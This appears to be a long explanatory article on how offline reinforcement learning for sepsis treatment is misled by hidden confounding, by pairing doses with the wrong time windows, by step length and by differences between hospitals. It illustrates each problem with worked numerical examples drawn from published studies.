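A doctor can see that the skin over a patient's knees is mottled, or press a fingertip and time how long its colour takes to return. Both signs show how well blood reaches the tissues, but hospital databases record them inconsistently, if at all. The doctor may also know how frail the patient was before the illness, what the family wants, and whether the team has decided to stop active treatment. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) note in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that emergency patients often have no earlier record at the hospital, so the data may omit other illnesses. For example, undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore the antibiotics, and it also makes the patient less likely to survive.

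The patient's trajectory can also be a hidden factor. The chart shows whether blood pressure is rising or falling, but a program that works from four-hour averages loses the trend within each step.

### One state, two kinds of patient

In a hypothetical example, 100 patients are in the same state, but 50 of them have a danger sign that nobody entered in the database. Doctors treat 45 of these 50 but only 5 of the other 50. The treatment helps patients both with and without the sign.

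| | Patients | Treated | Mortality with treatment | Mortality without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger sign | 50 | 45 | 50% | 60% |
| No danger sign | 50 | 5 | 8% | 10% |
| All, as recorded | 100 | 50 | 45.8% | 15% |

Among the 50 treated patients, an average of 22.5 with the sign and 0.4 without it die, or 45.8 per cent in total. Among the 50 untreated patients, 3 with the sign and 4.5 without it die, or 15 per cent. A program given only the last row will estimate that the treatment triples the risk of death. But 29 patients would die if doctors treated all 100, and 35 if they treated none.

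If the database recorded the sign, importance sampling would correct the error. Treated patients with the sign would get a weight of 1 ÷ 0.9 and those without it a weight of 1 ÷ 0.1, and the weighted mortality would be 29 per cent. Because the database does not record the sign, every patient's estimated chance of treatment is one half, so all treated patients get the same weight and the estimate stays at 45.8 per cent.

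Collecting more patients of the same kind makes the estimate more precise without moving it.

| Patients in the state | Estimated effect of treatment on mortality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +30.8 points | +14 to +48 |
| 10,000 | +30.8 points | +29.1 to +32.5 |
| 1,000,000 | +30.8 points | +30.6 to +31.0 |

The true effect is −6 points, which lies outside all three intervals. Conservative training doesn't help either. Doctors chose each option for half of the patients, so both options pass any minimum count, and a penalty on rare actions has little effect.

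### How large the error could be

Nobody can calculate the bias from a factor that isn't in the data, but researchers can calculate how strong the factor would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Such a sensitivity analysis assumes that hidden factors shift the odds of treatment by at most a factor Γ. For two patients in the same state *s* with hidden characteristics *u* and *u′*,

$$\frac{P(\text{treated}\mid s,u)\,/\,P(\text{untreated}\mid s,u)}{P(\text{treated}\mid s,u')\,/\,P(\text{untreated}\mid s,u')} \le \Gamma$$

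A Γ of 1 means hidden factors have no influence. In the example, the danger sign changes the odds of treatment from 1:9 to 9:1, so the true Γ is 81.

For a single decision, the assumption means that the odds of dying under the treatment can differ by at most a factor of Γ between the patients whom doctors treated and those whom they didn't. For example, the treated patients' mortality of 45.8 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.845. With Γ at 2, the other 50 patients' odds of dying could have been anywhere between 0.42 and 1.69 if doctors had treated them too, which means a mortality between 30 and 63 per cent. Averaging the two halves gives 38 to 54 per cent for treating everyone. The same calculation works for treating nobody.

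| Assumed Γ | Mortality if doctors treat everyone | Mortality if doctors treat nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 15% |
| 2 | 38% to 54% | 12% to 21% |
| 5 | 30% to 63% | 9% to 31% |
| 81 | 23% to 72% | 8% to 54% |

The two ranges begin to overlap at a Γ of about 4.8. Above that, an analyst can't tell from the records whether the treatment helps or harms. But the ranges include the true figures of 29 and 35 per cent only once Γ reaches about 7, so a limit of 5 would still have been too low. The data aren't enough to determine the right limit, so Namkoong and colleagues recommend choosing it with expert knowledge, for example by asking the doctors who made the decisions.

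### One confounded decision or fourteen

The AI Clinician's patients had about 14 treatment steps on average, and hidden factors could have influenced every one. Namkoong and colleagues use a deliberately simple example to show how quickly the resulting bias can grow. In their example, the treatment has no effect, and a hidden trait that half of the patients have is all that determines who does well. Doctors are slightly more likely to treat patients with the trait.

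With a Γ of 1.2, doctors would treat patients with the unobserved trait 52.3 per cent of the time at each step, and the others 47.7 per cent of the time. A doctor would hardly notice the difference. Over 14 steps, however, the trait multiplies the odds of always getting the treatment rather than never getting it by 1.2¹⁴, or about 13. Of the patients treated at every step, 78 per cent would do well, compared with 22 per cent of those never treated. Off-policy evaluation would therefore rate a useless treatment as highly effective, even with unlimited data.

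Namkoong and colleagues conclude that off-policy evaluation is almost always open to doubt if hidden factors can affect every decision. They therefore concentrate on cases where such factors affect only one decision, such as the first dose of antibiotics in sepsis. The admitting doctor may act on impressions that are not in the database, but the team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

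They tested this on a simulator with four vital signs, diabetes status, and three on-or-off treatments. The policies they compared differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start, and giving them was better in the simulator. When the researchers generated records with a Γ of 2, the usual estimate exaggerated the benefit of antibiotics. With a true Γ of 5, their bounds showed that antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A simpler bound stopped showing this at an assumed Γ of 1.75. That bound counts every bad outcome Γ times and every good one 1/Γ times, without requiring the new weights to add up to the original number of patients.

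The simulation shows that useful bounds are possible, but its assumption doesn't fit fluids and vasopressors well. Doctors reconsider these doses every few hours, looking at the patient each time, and the guidelines leave them a lot of freedom. Namkoong and colleagues say that even two to five confounded decisions would need a new method, and that estimation became difficult beyond about ten steps.

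Later work considers longer sequences. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives bounds for processes that continue indefinitely and demonstrates them on a gridworld, a toy task of moving between squares. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization Under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes memoryless hidden factors, which are independent from one step to the next, from persistent ones. Frailty is persistent, so it could push all of a patient's treatment decisions in the same direction, as the trait does in the simple case.

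### Training against hidden confounding

A program can also account for the uncertainty while it learns. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, estimate a policy's worst-case value under a given limit on confounding and look for the policy with the highest worst-case value.

Choosing the lowest worst-case mortality can still lead to the wrong treatment. In the table above, treating nobody has the lower worst case at every Γ, so this rule would withhold a treatment that works. Hess and colleagues also extend their method to improving on a baseline such as standard care, which would be safer here. Mortality was 30.4 per cent under the doctors' mix of treating and not treating. With Γ at 5, it could be 31 per cent if nobody were treated and 63 per cent if everyone were, so neither policy is certain to be an improvement.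 A rule that required certainty would therefore leave the decision to the doctors. Mortality would then be 4.6 points lower than if nobody were treated, though 1.4 points higher than if everyone were.

Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, don't set a limit in advance. They train several models, which they call compatible worlds, each with its own assumptions about hidden factors and each fitted to the same records. For the 100 patients in the example, one such world has no danger sign and a harmful treatment, while another has a danger sign and a helpful treatment. Both reproduce the recorded mortality exactly. If the worlds disagree about the value of an action, the method subtracts a penalty from the training target:

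$$Q'_{\text{target}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{target}}(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_w\big[Q_w(s,a)\big]$$

Here $Q_w$ is the value in world *w*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The variance measures what Pace and colleagues call delphic uncertainty, which, unlike uncertainty from small samples, doesn't shrink as records accumulate. They add the penalty to conservative Q-learning, so the program is also less likely to recommend rare actions.

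They tested the method on simulated sepsis patients, one in five of whom had diabetes. The simulated doctors knew who had diabetes, but the learning program didn't. In the main comparison, this knowledge could change the probability of a treatment by a factor of up to 46. On a scale from 0 to 100, the results were:

| Training method | Score on simulated patients |
|---|---|
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 18.5 |
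| Conservative Q-learning | 31.1 |
| Imitation of the doctors | 38.5 |
| Delphic offline RL | 54.9 |
| Trial and error on the simulator | 67.8 |

This large gain supports the point that guarding against rare actions is not enough, but it depends on how the program uses the uncertainty. When Pace and colleagues excluded actions above an uncertainty threshold instead of penalising them, the score fell to 24.6, below that of ordinary conservative Q-learning. The test also suits the method, because the hidden factor is a single trait that stays fixed throughout, as the models assume. In a real hospital, the true explanation may not be among the worlds the researchers trained, and Pace and colleagues say that how best to choose these worlds is still an open question.

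The test of Delphic offline RL on real records used more than 33,000 intensive-care stays in Bern, most of them not specifically for sepsis. The researchers removed up to 14 recorded variables, such as age, weight and diagnoses, trained the programs without them, and restored them for the evaluation. With all 14 missing, Delphic offline RL scored 62.2, conservative Q-learning 59.3 and imitation 59.6. With none missing, conservative Q-learning scored slightly higher than Delphic offline RL, at 68.2 compared with 67.6. These scores are off-policy estimates and have the usual weaknesses of such estimates.

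The Delphic policy differed most from the doctors' treatment at SOFA scores of about 15 to 20, where it recommended less fluid and less vasopressor. Pace and colleagues think this caution may be reasonable when a treatment's side effects are uncertain, and one of the clinicians they consulted said something similar. But leaving shock untreated is also dangerous, and earlier programs undertreated the sickest patients by mistake. The estimated scores don't show whether this policy is right to treat less or is making the same mistake.

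### When treatment stops because the patient is dying

Decisions to end treatment can also mislead a program. When a team switches to comfort care, it lowers or stops the vasopressors even though the patient is getting worse. A program that imitates doctors may learn from this to give less support to deteriorating patients.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* looked for this pattern in August 2026. It replaced the lactate values of test patients from MIMIC-III with each of 15 levels, from low to very high, left everything else unchanged, and recorded how the recommended treatment changed. Rising lactate is a sign of worsening shock, so treatment should not become weaker as lactate rises.

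One model imitated the doctors and took their previous doses as input. Its recommended treatment fell by about 15 per cent at moderate to high lactate, then partly recovered at the highest levels. The correlation between lactate and treatment was −0.67. A second model didn't use past doses and learned partly from outcomes, with a conservative penalty. Its recommended treatment rose steadily by about 10 per cent. The first model did better on the usual tests. It matched the doctors' doses more closely and scored 65.3 on fitted Q-evaluation, compared with 63.4 for the second.

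The result is good evidence that close imitation and a high estimated value can hide a dangerous response. The evidence that end-of-life care caused this response is weaker, because the records didn't label the goal of care and the researchers had to infer the cause. Their measure of treatment also combines fluids and vasopressors into one number, so a cut in fluid alone could lower it. The two models differ in several ways, so the audit can't show which difference prevented the problem.

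Programs that learn from survival should be affected in the opposite direction. If the records include many patients who died soon after their vasopressors stopped, stopping will look deadly and continuing will look better than it is. The AI Clinician's developers tried to prevent this by excluding these patients. They set their exclusion criteria before the analysis, and keeping these patients in would probably have been worse.

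The rule is only a guess at what the team intended. It misses patients who never received a vasopressor and those whose doctors kept the drug running but agreed not to raise the dose. It can also remove the wrong patients. Suppose doctors stop vasopressors in 100 patients who seem to be recovering, and four of them unexpectedly die within a day. If those four were off the drugs when data collection ended, the rule removes them, and stopping looks safer than it was. A recorded decision to withdraw treatment would distinguish deaths that followed withdrawal from unexpected ones, but the eICU database usually lacks one.

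### Whether the recorded measurements are enough

Defenders of these programs can argue that the AI Clinician's 48 variables capture most of what matters. Mottled skin, for example, usually comes with a high lactate or low blood pressure, so those measurements partly convey the same information. The AI Clinician's recommendations give this argument some support. If confounding by severity dominated its estimates, vasopressors should look harmful, yet it recommends them more often than doctors gave them. However, noise in the estimates could produce the same increase.

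The Bern records also support the reply to some extent. When Pace and colleagues hid only the patients' ages, conservative Q-learning's score fell from 68.2 to 64.4, and the other 200 or so variables apparently made up for much of the lost information. Hiding all 14 variables lowered the score by about nine points. But someone had thought all of these variables worth recording, and a doctor's impression of a patient may be less correlated with the rest of the chart.

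A recorded measurement can correlate strongly with the hidden danger sign and still leave a large error. Suppose that in the 100-patient example, a lactate test agrees with the sign 95 per cent of the time, and the program uses the test to split patients into two states. In the high-lactate state, treatment actually lowers mortality from 57.5 to 47.9 per cent, but recorded mortality is 43.9 per cent without treatment and 49.8 per cent with it. Treatment still looks harmful because the few untreated patients in that state include many who never had the sign. It also looks harmful in the low-lactate state. The confounding in this example is very strong, and the same test could be good enough if it were weaker.

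Recording a variable doesn't guarantee that the program adjusts for it properly, either. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies to choose clot-preventing drugs and statins for 44,894 stroke patients at 20 Korean hospitals. The reward depended mainly on disability after three months, and one version added a penalty for early deterioration. With that version, fitted Q-evaluation estimated that the learned policy was better than the doctors' by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). This estimated gain was statistically significant but small, equal to about 6 per cent of one point on a seven-level disability scale.

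Rhee then trained a separate model to predict each patient's outcome from information available before treatment, and used only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes as the reward. The estimated gain fell to 0.0025, with a p-value of 0.291. When the outcome was disability after one year, an estimated gain of 0.0133 became a loss of 0.0004. A standard check for unmeasured confounding had suggested that only a very strong hidden factor could explain the first result. The check did not detect the bias because it came from severity, which was already in the data and affected the estimate through the reward.

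The adjustment may also have removed some real benefit, but Rhee puts this at no more than about 27 per cent, too little to restore the original gain. The first estimate is also suspect because, in a correct evaluation, the adjustment would not have changed the gap between the two policies. It subtracts a number that depends only on a patient's condition at the start, which lowers the value of every policy by the same amount. The prediction model used 743 variables and the policies only 421, so the extra variables may have contained the confounding. Alternatively, the evaluation network may have had the information it needed but failed to separate severity from treatment.

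Rhee's study concerns two decisions in stroke care, and almost nothing in the data changed between them, so the size of the error is weak evidence about sepsis. The AI Clinician's reward also depends heavily on how sick patients were initially. Rhee notes that neither the AI Clinician's evaluation nor that of Choi and colleagues included such a test.

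## How timing and data preparation change the recommended dose

Even a complete record can mislead a program if researchers put its entries in the wrong order. Before training, they decide which doses go with which measurements. The design that the AI Clinician popularised uses measurements from a four-hour step as the state and treatment from the same four hours as the action. If a doctor picks a dose at noon, the state can therefore include the patient's average blood pressure from noon to four, which the doctor couldn't have known.

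Tang, Yao, Parbhoo and Wiens examined this mistake in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. According to Emory University, where Tang works, 80 per cent of the papers they checked on reinforcement learning for sepsis had made the mistake, including their own earlier work.

### One window, hour by hour

Suppose two patients each have an average blood pressure of 57 mm Hg between 8:00 and noon. Their doctors start norepinephrine just after the 13:00 reading. Only one patient responds.

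| Time | Patient who responds | Patient who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 54 | 54 |
| 13:00 (norepinephrine starts) | 54 | 54 |
| 14:00 | 66 | 54 |
| 15:00 | 70 | 54 |
| Average for the window | 61 | 54 |

The doctors made the same decision for two patients in the same condition. But if researchers pair each dose with the average blood pressure from its own time window, the program learns that one patient got norepinephrine at a pressure of 61 and the other at 54, because that average already includes the drug's effect.

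The remedy is to pair each dose with the measurements from the window before it. If $o_k$ stands for the measurements in window *k* and $u_k$ for the treatment given in that window, then

$$\text{same-window pairing: } (o_k,\, u_k) \qquad\qquad \text{corrected pairing: } (o_k,\, u_{k+1})$$

Both patients now have a pressure of 57 when they get norepinephrine, and the readings of 61 and 54 count as part of what happened afterwards. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) uses this pairing, with a state that summarises all windows up to *k*. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, 2025) also uses it. Most of its windows run from 6:00 to 6:00 the next day, because doctors make most decisions on their rounds soon after 6:00.

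### How the wrong pairing reverses a recommendation

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with low blood pressure in the morning, doctors give norepinephrine to 50, chosen at random.

| | Patients | Survivors | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, pressure rises | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Treated, pressure stays low | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All treated | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Untreated, pressure stays low | 50 | 30 | 60% |

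Suppose norepinephrine raises survival from 60 to 70 per cent. If each dose is paired with the blood pressure from the same time window, patients who responded to the drug no longer count as having low pressure. The low-pressure state then contains all 50 untreated patients but only the 20 treated patients who didn't respond. Survival is 40 per cent among those 20 and 60 per cent among the untreated, so the program learns to withhold the drug.

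The 30 patients who responded end up in the same higher-blood-pressure state as milder cases who never needed the drug. If 85 per cent of those milder patients survive, norepinephrine looks helpful for them too, even if it has no effect on them. The program then recommends too little norepinephrine for patients in shock and too much for the mildly ill.

A test set prepared in the same way would seem to support the mistaken recommendation. In its low-pressure state, 38 of 70 patients survived under the doctors' treatment, or 54 per cent, so withholding the drug looks like an improvement of nearly 6 points. But at the bedside the program has only the morning's measurements, and if it withholds the drug from all 100 patients, 60 survive instead of the 65 who survived under the doctors. More test patients wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same preparation would put them in the same wrong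 states.

In simulations that Tang and colleagues based on clinical data, programs with this flaw recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. These programs left simulated mortality unchanged, while corrected programs lowered it by 8 to 10 per cent. Emory University doesn't specify whether that means 8 to 10 per cent of deaths or 8 to 10 percentage points. If 20 per cent of patients would otherwise die, cutting deaths by 9 per cent leaves mortality at 18.2 per cent, while a cut of 9 percentage points leaves it at 11 per cent. Either way, the simulations are better evidence that the pairing matters than of how many real patients a corrected program would save.

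Pairing treatments with measurements taken afterward can't explain every program that undertreats the sickest patients. In 2020, Lu and colleagues avoided this error by ending each time step at the moment of treatment and moving later measurements to the next step. Their program still recommended less treatment for the sickest patients than doctors gave, and more for the mildly ill.

### When the reason for a dose comes minutes before it

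The corrected pairing can also put events in the wrong order. Suppose a patient is stable all morning, her blood pressure collapses at 13:00, and her doctor starts norepinephrine at 13:10. Her recorded state comes from the morning, so in the training data she is stable when she gets norepinephrine and collapses afterward. The collapse that led to the dose then looks like a result of it, which makes the drug seem harmful.

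*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) measured how often this happens with insulin. The study searched the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV for high glucose readings followed by an increase in insulin, and low readings followed by a reduction. With one-hour windows, both events fell in the same window in more than 70 per cent of these pairs, so the corrected pairing reversed their order. The share grew with longer windows.

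This is what one would expect, since the median delay between a high reading and the response was 14 minutes. A reading at a random time and a response 14 minutes later fall in the same one-hour window about 77 per cent of the time, and in the same four-hour window about 94 per cent. Doctors can also start or raise norepinephrine within minutes when blood pressure collapses, so sepsis records probably have the same problem.

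Lu and colleagues' method handles this case better because it ends the step at 13:10, which keeps the collapse in the current state and puts the drug's effect in the next state. The method works less well when doctors change the dose several times within a step, which is more likely in a four-hour step than in a one-hour step.

### Choosing the length of a step

Shorter time steps give the program more recent data about the patient, but they make its policy harder to evaluate. An 80-hour record contains 20 four-hour decisions or 80 one-hour decisions. If a policy has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing with the doctors at each step, independently of the other steps, it matches them throughout in 12 per cent of records divided into four-hour steps and in 0.02 per cent of those divided into one-hour steps.

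Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. They trained every policy with batch-constrained Q-learning, estimating doctors' choices either from the most similar recorded cases or with a neural network. To make the comparison fairer, they translated each policy's doses so that they could test it on data with any step length.

Their reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, and they didn't discount it in the evaluation, so a value can be read as a survival percentage. The table shows results on test data with one-hour steps and gives effective sample sizes in brackets. The clinicians' value was 94.1.

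| Step length used in training | Doctors' choices from similar cases | Doctors' choices from a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (48) | 95.7 (160) |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (47) | 93.8 (68) |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (26) | 90.6 (30) |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (50) | 96.4 (16) |

The ranking of step lengths nearly reverses between the two versions. Four-hour steps scored highest and eight-hour steps lowest in the similar-cases version, and these two swapped places in the neural-network version. The highest score in each column also has the smallest effective sample size. On test data with four-hour steps, all four policies in the similar-cases version scored between 94.4 and 94.9. Sun and Tang concluded that one- or two-hour steps with the similar-cases version gave the best and most stable results overall, though the evidence for stability is stronger than the evidence for better survival.

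These small differences don't show that four-hour steps are safe, since every test used records that the researchers had already cut into steps. Frost and colleagues avoided this limitation by using a type 1 diabetes simulator, where each program could treat virtual patients. In place of a doctor, a trained policy adjusted insulin at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. The researchers then trained offline programs on the resulting records, either with the original timings or converted to regular steps.

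With the original timings, conservative Q-learning and a related method both did better than the simulated doctor. With four-hour steps, every program did worse than the doctor, and up to 60 per cent worse than programs trained on the original timings. The four-hour programs used the corrected pairing, so correct pairing and conservative training together didn't prevent the drop in performance. Fitted Q-evaluation on the converted records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the programs achieved.

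The size of this effect may not carry over to sepsis. The simulated doctor made a new decision about every 65 minutes on average, so a four-hour step merged nearly four decisions. The timing was also unrelated to the patient's condition, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their simple simulator may exaggerate the damage, and the final test used only six virtual patients. But the failure of the retrospective test is still relevant to sepsis, because four-hour steps are standard there and researchers usually evaluate policies on records prepared in the same way.

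Very short time steps didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers split every insulin decision into ten-minute decisions, retrospective estimates became fairly accurate, but most programs still did no better than the simulated doctor. A two-hour infusion becomes twelve choices, and the program can make a mistake at each one.

Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original intervals and telling the program how long each one lasted. This turns the problem into a semi-Markov decision process, in which the training target becomes

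$$\text{target} = r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\, V(s')$$

where Δ*t* is the time until the next decision and *r* includes any rewards along the way. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, a later state worth 80 contributes 79.6 if the doctor reassesses the patient after half an hour and 76.8 after four hours. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* explains how to add this to nearly any offline method that learns values. Few researchers have done so. Of 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had converted their data to regular steps, and only one explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

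### Other choices that change the dose

Lu and colleagues' standard program used one-hour steps, included earlier treatment in the state, and got a reward at each step if the patient's predicted risk of death fell. They also changed these settings and compared how often the resulting programs recommended each of the 25 actions.

| Change to the program | Effect on its recommendations |
|---|---|
| Leave out earlier treatment | A vasopressor at every time point |
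| Four-hour steps instead of one-hour | Vasopressors 40% more often, fluid alone 34% less often |
| Reward based on survival and final SOFA score | More high fluid doses; in one version, the top fluid level 40% of the time |
| A different standard network to summarise the patient's history | Fluid much more often |

Earlier treatment belongs in the state. A patient who has already had five litres of fluid is less likely to be given more fluid and more likely to do badly. If the state leaves out the five litres, the data show only that patients who got no more fluid did worse, and the program learns that more is better. Lu and colleagues point out that three earlier sepsis programs based on deep Q-networks had left this information out.

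The choice of network is more worrying, because there is no medical reason to prefer either one. It also changed the effect of the other settings. Four-hour steps led to more high vasopressor doses with one network and more high fluid doses with the other. A researcher who tested step length with only one network would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

These comparisons probably understate the instability because they add up recommendations over all patients. Two programs could recommend norepinephrine equally often but for entirely different people. Gottesman and colleagues' comparison of clustered models instead checked whether the models recommended the same action for the same patient, and found agreement of only 26 and 14 per cent. But it counted any difference between the 25 actions as disagreement, even one between neighbouring dose levels that a doctor might consider trivial.

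Researchers also choose the list of actions before training. Gottesman and colleagues' program overused breathing tubes because it had no other treatment to recommend. Most sepsis programs can't recommend antibiotics or surgery, so they can respond to a patient's decline only by changing the fluid or vasopressor dose. But adding treatments leaves fewer examples of each action to learn from. A single yes-or-no choice about ventilation would turn 25 actions into 50 and cut the average number of examples for each combination of state and action in Choudhary and colleagues' data from about 13 to about 6.

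### Rare patients and everyone else

Clustering again from a new random start should change recommendations most when they depend on few cases. In the earlier example, treatment A had 80 deaths among 200 patients and treatment B had one death among five. If re-clustering puts another patient who died into each group, A's estimated value falls from 20 to 19.4, while B's falls from 60 to 33. Neither Gottesman and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues reported agreement separately for patients with many and few similar cases, so the larger effect on recommendations based on few cases is an inference from this arithmetic.

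Researchers can detect this instability by training the program repeatedly. Lu and colleagues suggest looking for recommendations that stay the same across many settings, then asking medical experts to assess them and estimating their effects with more stable methods.

Repeated training won't reveal wrong pairing, because every version learns from the same misaligned records and all of them may recommend the same wrong dose. Wrong pairing affects common patients as well as rare ones, and probably does the most damage when a patient's condition changes quickly within a step. A limited set of actions is likely to do the most harm to patients with unusual needs, such as the man in Ji and colleagues' study whose airway was blocked by a tumour.

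All of these errors could affect the recommendation for the 28-year-old woman with a failing liver. Any timing error in the records of the patients grouped with her would affect her recommended dose, and a new random start could group her with different patients and change the dose.

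## Tests in other hospitals and in randomised trials

The dose for the 28-year-old woman also depends on which hospital's patients the program learned from. External validation tests the program on patients from hospitals whose records the developers did not use for training. It can show whether the program still works with different laboratories, infusion pumps and medical habits, but not whether patients would live longer if doctors followed it, because doctors in the new hospitals chose the treatments themselves. Measuring the effect on survival requires a trial that randomly assigns patients or hospitals to the program.

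### What a second hospital can show

A policy can carry over to another hospital only if a state describes the same kind of patient in both hospitals, the recorded doses mean the same thing, and patients respond to them in the same way. External validation tests these three conditions together, so a bad result doesn't show which one failed.

A good result in another hospital can also be misleading, because hidden confounding is often present there too. In the earlier example of 100 patients in one state, 50 have a danger sign that is missing from the database, and treating everyone lowers mortality from 35 to 29 per cent. The table shows what an analyst would find in three hospitals with identical patients but different treatment habits.

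| Hospital | Treated, with the sign | Treated, without the sign | Mortality, treated | Mortality, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 45.8% | 15% |
| B | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 41.6% | 20% |
| C | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 29% | 35% |

A program trained at hospital A learns to withhold a treatment that works, and data from hospital B seem to support that choice. The error shows up only in data from hospital C, where doctors ignore the danger sign when choosing treatment. Doctors nearly everywhere give more treatment to patients who look worse, so most real hospitals probably resemble B more than C.

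### The AI Clinician in 128 intensive-care units

Komorowski and colleagues tested the AI Clinician on a research database from Philips with more than 3.3 million admissions to 459 American intensive-care units. They excluded 331 of the units because too little of their data on fluids and vasopressors was usable. The test used 79,073 admissions with sepsis from the remaining 128 units.

Without the exclusions, a patient who died on high-dose norepinephrine in a unit that doesn't transmit infusion data would appear to have received none. Komorowski and colleagues explain that many hospitals recorded vital signs and prescriptions but not infusion pump rates, and that norepinephrine prescriptions alone appeared under more than 10,000 free-text labels. However, the test provides no evidence about the 72 per cent of units that they left out. The AI Clinician couldn't run in a unit without infusion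 data anyway, because a patient's recent doses are part of the state.

Jeter and colleagues objected that the filter was still too loose. It required an average of six records a day, enough for one in each four-hour step, but all six could fall within a single step and leave the other 20 hours empty. The Boston data averaged 20.4 fluid records and 31.1 vasopressor records a day. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues defended the sensible decision to exclude whole hospitals but didn't address gaps in the hospitals that passed. Jeter and colleagues didn't show that such gaps were common, so how much they matter is unknown.

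Jeter and colleagues also made a weaker objection. They calculated from the published flow chart that 83.5 per cent of the patients had sepsis, which would be implausibly high for intensive care. But their denominator contained only patients who had already received antibiotics and had samples taken for culture. When Komorowski and colleagues added back the 901,383 patients who lacked one or the other, the rate fell to 10.4 per cent. They also denied using a modified definition of sepsis. The definition was the same in both databases, but they had to extract the data differently. In Boston they collected data around the onset of sepsis, while in the other units they used data from the first 72 hours after admission for patients whose sepsis began within 36 hours.

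The two groups of patients differed considerably:

| | Boston | 128 other units |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 17,083 | 79,073 |
| Main diagnosis sepsis or pneumonia | 34.1% | 52.3% |
| Main diagnosis cardiovascular | 30.8% | 14.2% |
| Average SOFA score at the start | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Received a vasopressor | 35.3% | 30.2% |
| Died in hospital | 11.3% | 16.4% |
| Died within 90 days | 18.9% | Not available |

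Patients in the other units had lower SOFA scores but died more often, so the same score didn't mean the same risk of death in both places. Some of this could be due to missing measurements, if they were scored as normal, or to differences in care or in illnesses that the score leaves out.

The AI Clinician learned from 90-day survival, but the other units recorded only deaths in hospital. In Boston, about 40 per cent of the deaths within 90 days came after patients had left hospital. A policy that delayed some deaths until after discharge would therefore look better in the external test than it was. Komorowski and colleagues found that the model also performed well in Boston when they trained it on hospital deaths. This makes hospital deaths a more reasonable substitute, but what happened to patients in the other units after discharge remains unknown.

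The test also produced a single pooled value for all 128 units, which averaged about 620 patients each, so a policy could harm patients in a dozen units without changing that value much. The two databases also shared some flaws. Both recorded laboratory results under the time when staff took the sample, so the AI Clinician sometimes had results that doctors were still waiting for. Testing on a second set of records with the same timestamps can't expose this problem, but a test on live data would.

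### How ordinary patients become rare

A policy's average value in a hospital *H* depends on which patients come through its doors and on how they respond there:

$$V_H(\pi) = \sum_s P_H(s)\, V_H^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $P_H(s)$ is the share of patients in hospital *H* who start in state *s*, and $V_H^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of that state under the policy in that hospital. Suppose the policy has learned a bad dose for one state, which lowers the value there by 20 points. If 0.2 per cent of patients in the training hospital start in that state, the average falls by 0.04 points, which is too little to notice. In a hospital where 5 per cent of patients start there, the same mistake lowers the average by 1 point.

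*Transportability and Implementation Challenges* (2022) compared patients in Boston and Utrecht to see whether an early-warning score for septic shock could be used in both places. By the same criteria, 31.3 per cent of sepsis patients in Utrecht had septic shock, compared with 23.3 per cent in Boston, and the time until shock began also differed. A treatment policy would be harder to transfer than a score that only predicts who will get worse, because patients in both places would also need to respond to each dose in the same way.

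Local practice can make some patients rare in a hospital's records even if the illnesses are the same as elsewhere. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program on the records of patients in California who were already receiving norepinephrine. The program recommends when to add vasopressin, a hormone used as a second vasopressor. They tested it on three other collections of records. The doses in the table are in µg per kg per minute.

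| | California (training) | Boston | eICU hospitals | Pittsburgh network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,608 | 3,056 | 910 | 6,251 |
| Norepinephrine at onset of shock, middle half of patients | 0.03–0.10 | 0.06–0.23 | 0.12–0.46 | 0.06–0.45 |
| Received vasopressin | 25% | 48% | 20% | 24% |
| Median norepinephrine when doctors added vasopressin | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| On a ventilator at onset of shock | 19% | 1% | 8% | 57% |
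| Died in hospital | 44% | 38% | 28% | 43% |

At the onset of shock, three quarters of the eICU patients were on at least 0.12 of norepinephrine, while three quarters of the California patients were on 0.10 or less. A typical eICU patient was therefore unusual compared with the training data. A patient on 0.5 of norepinephrine and no vasopressin would be routine in Pittsburgh, but doctors in California had usually added vasopressin well before the dose got that high. The few California patients who hadn't received it by then may have been exceptions for a reason the database doesn't record.

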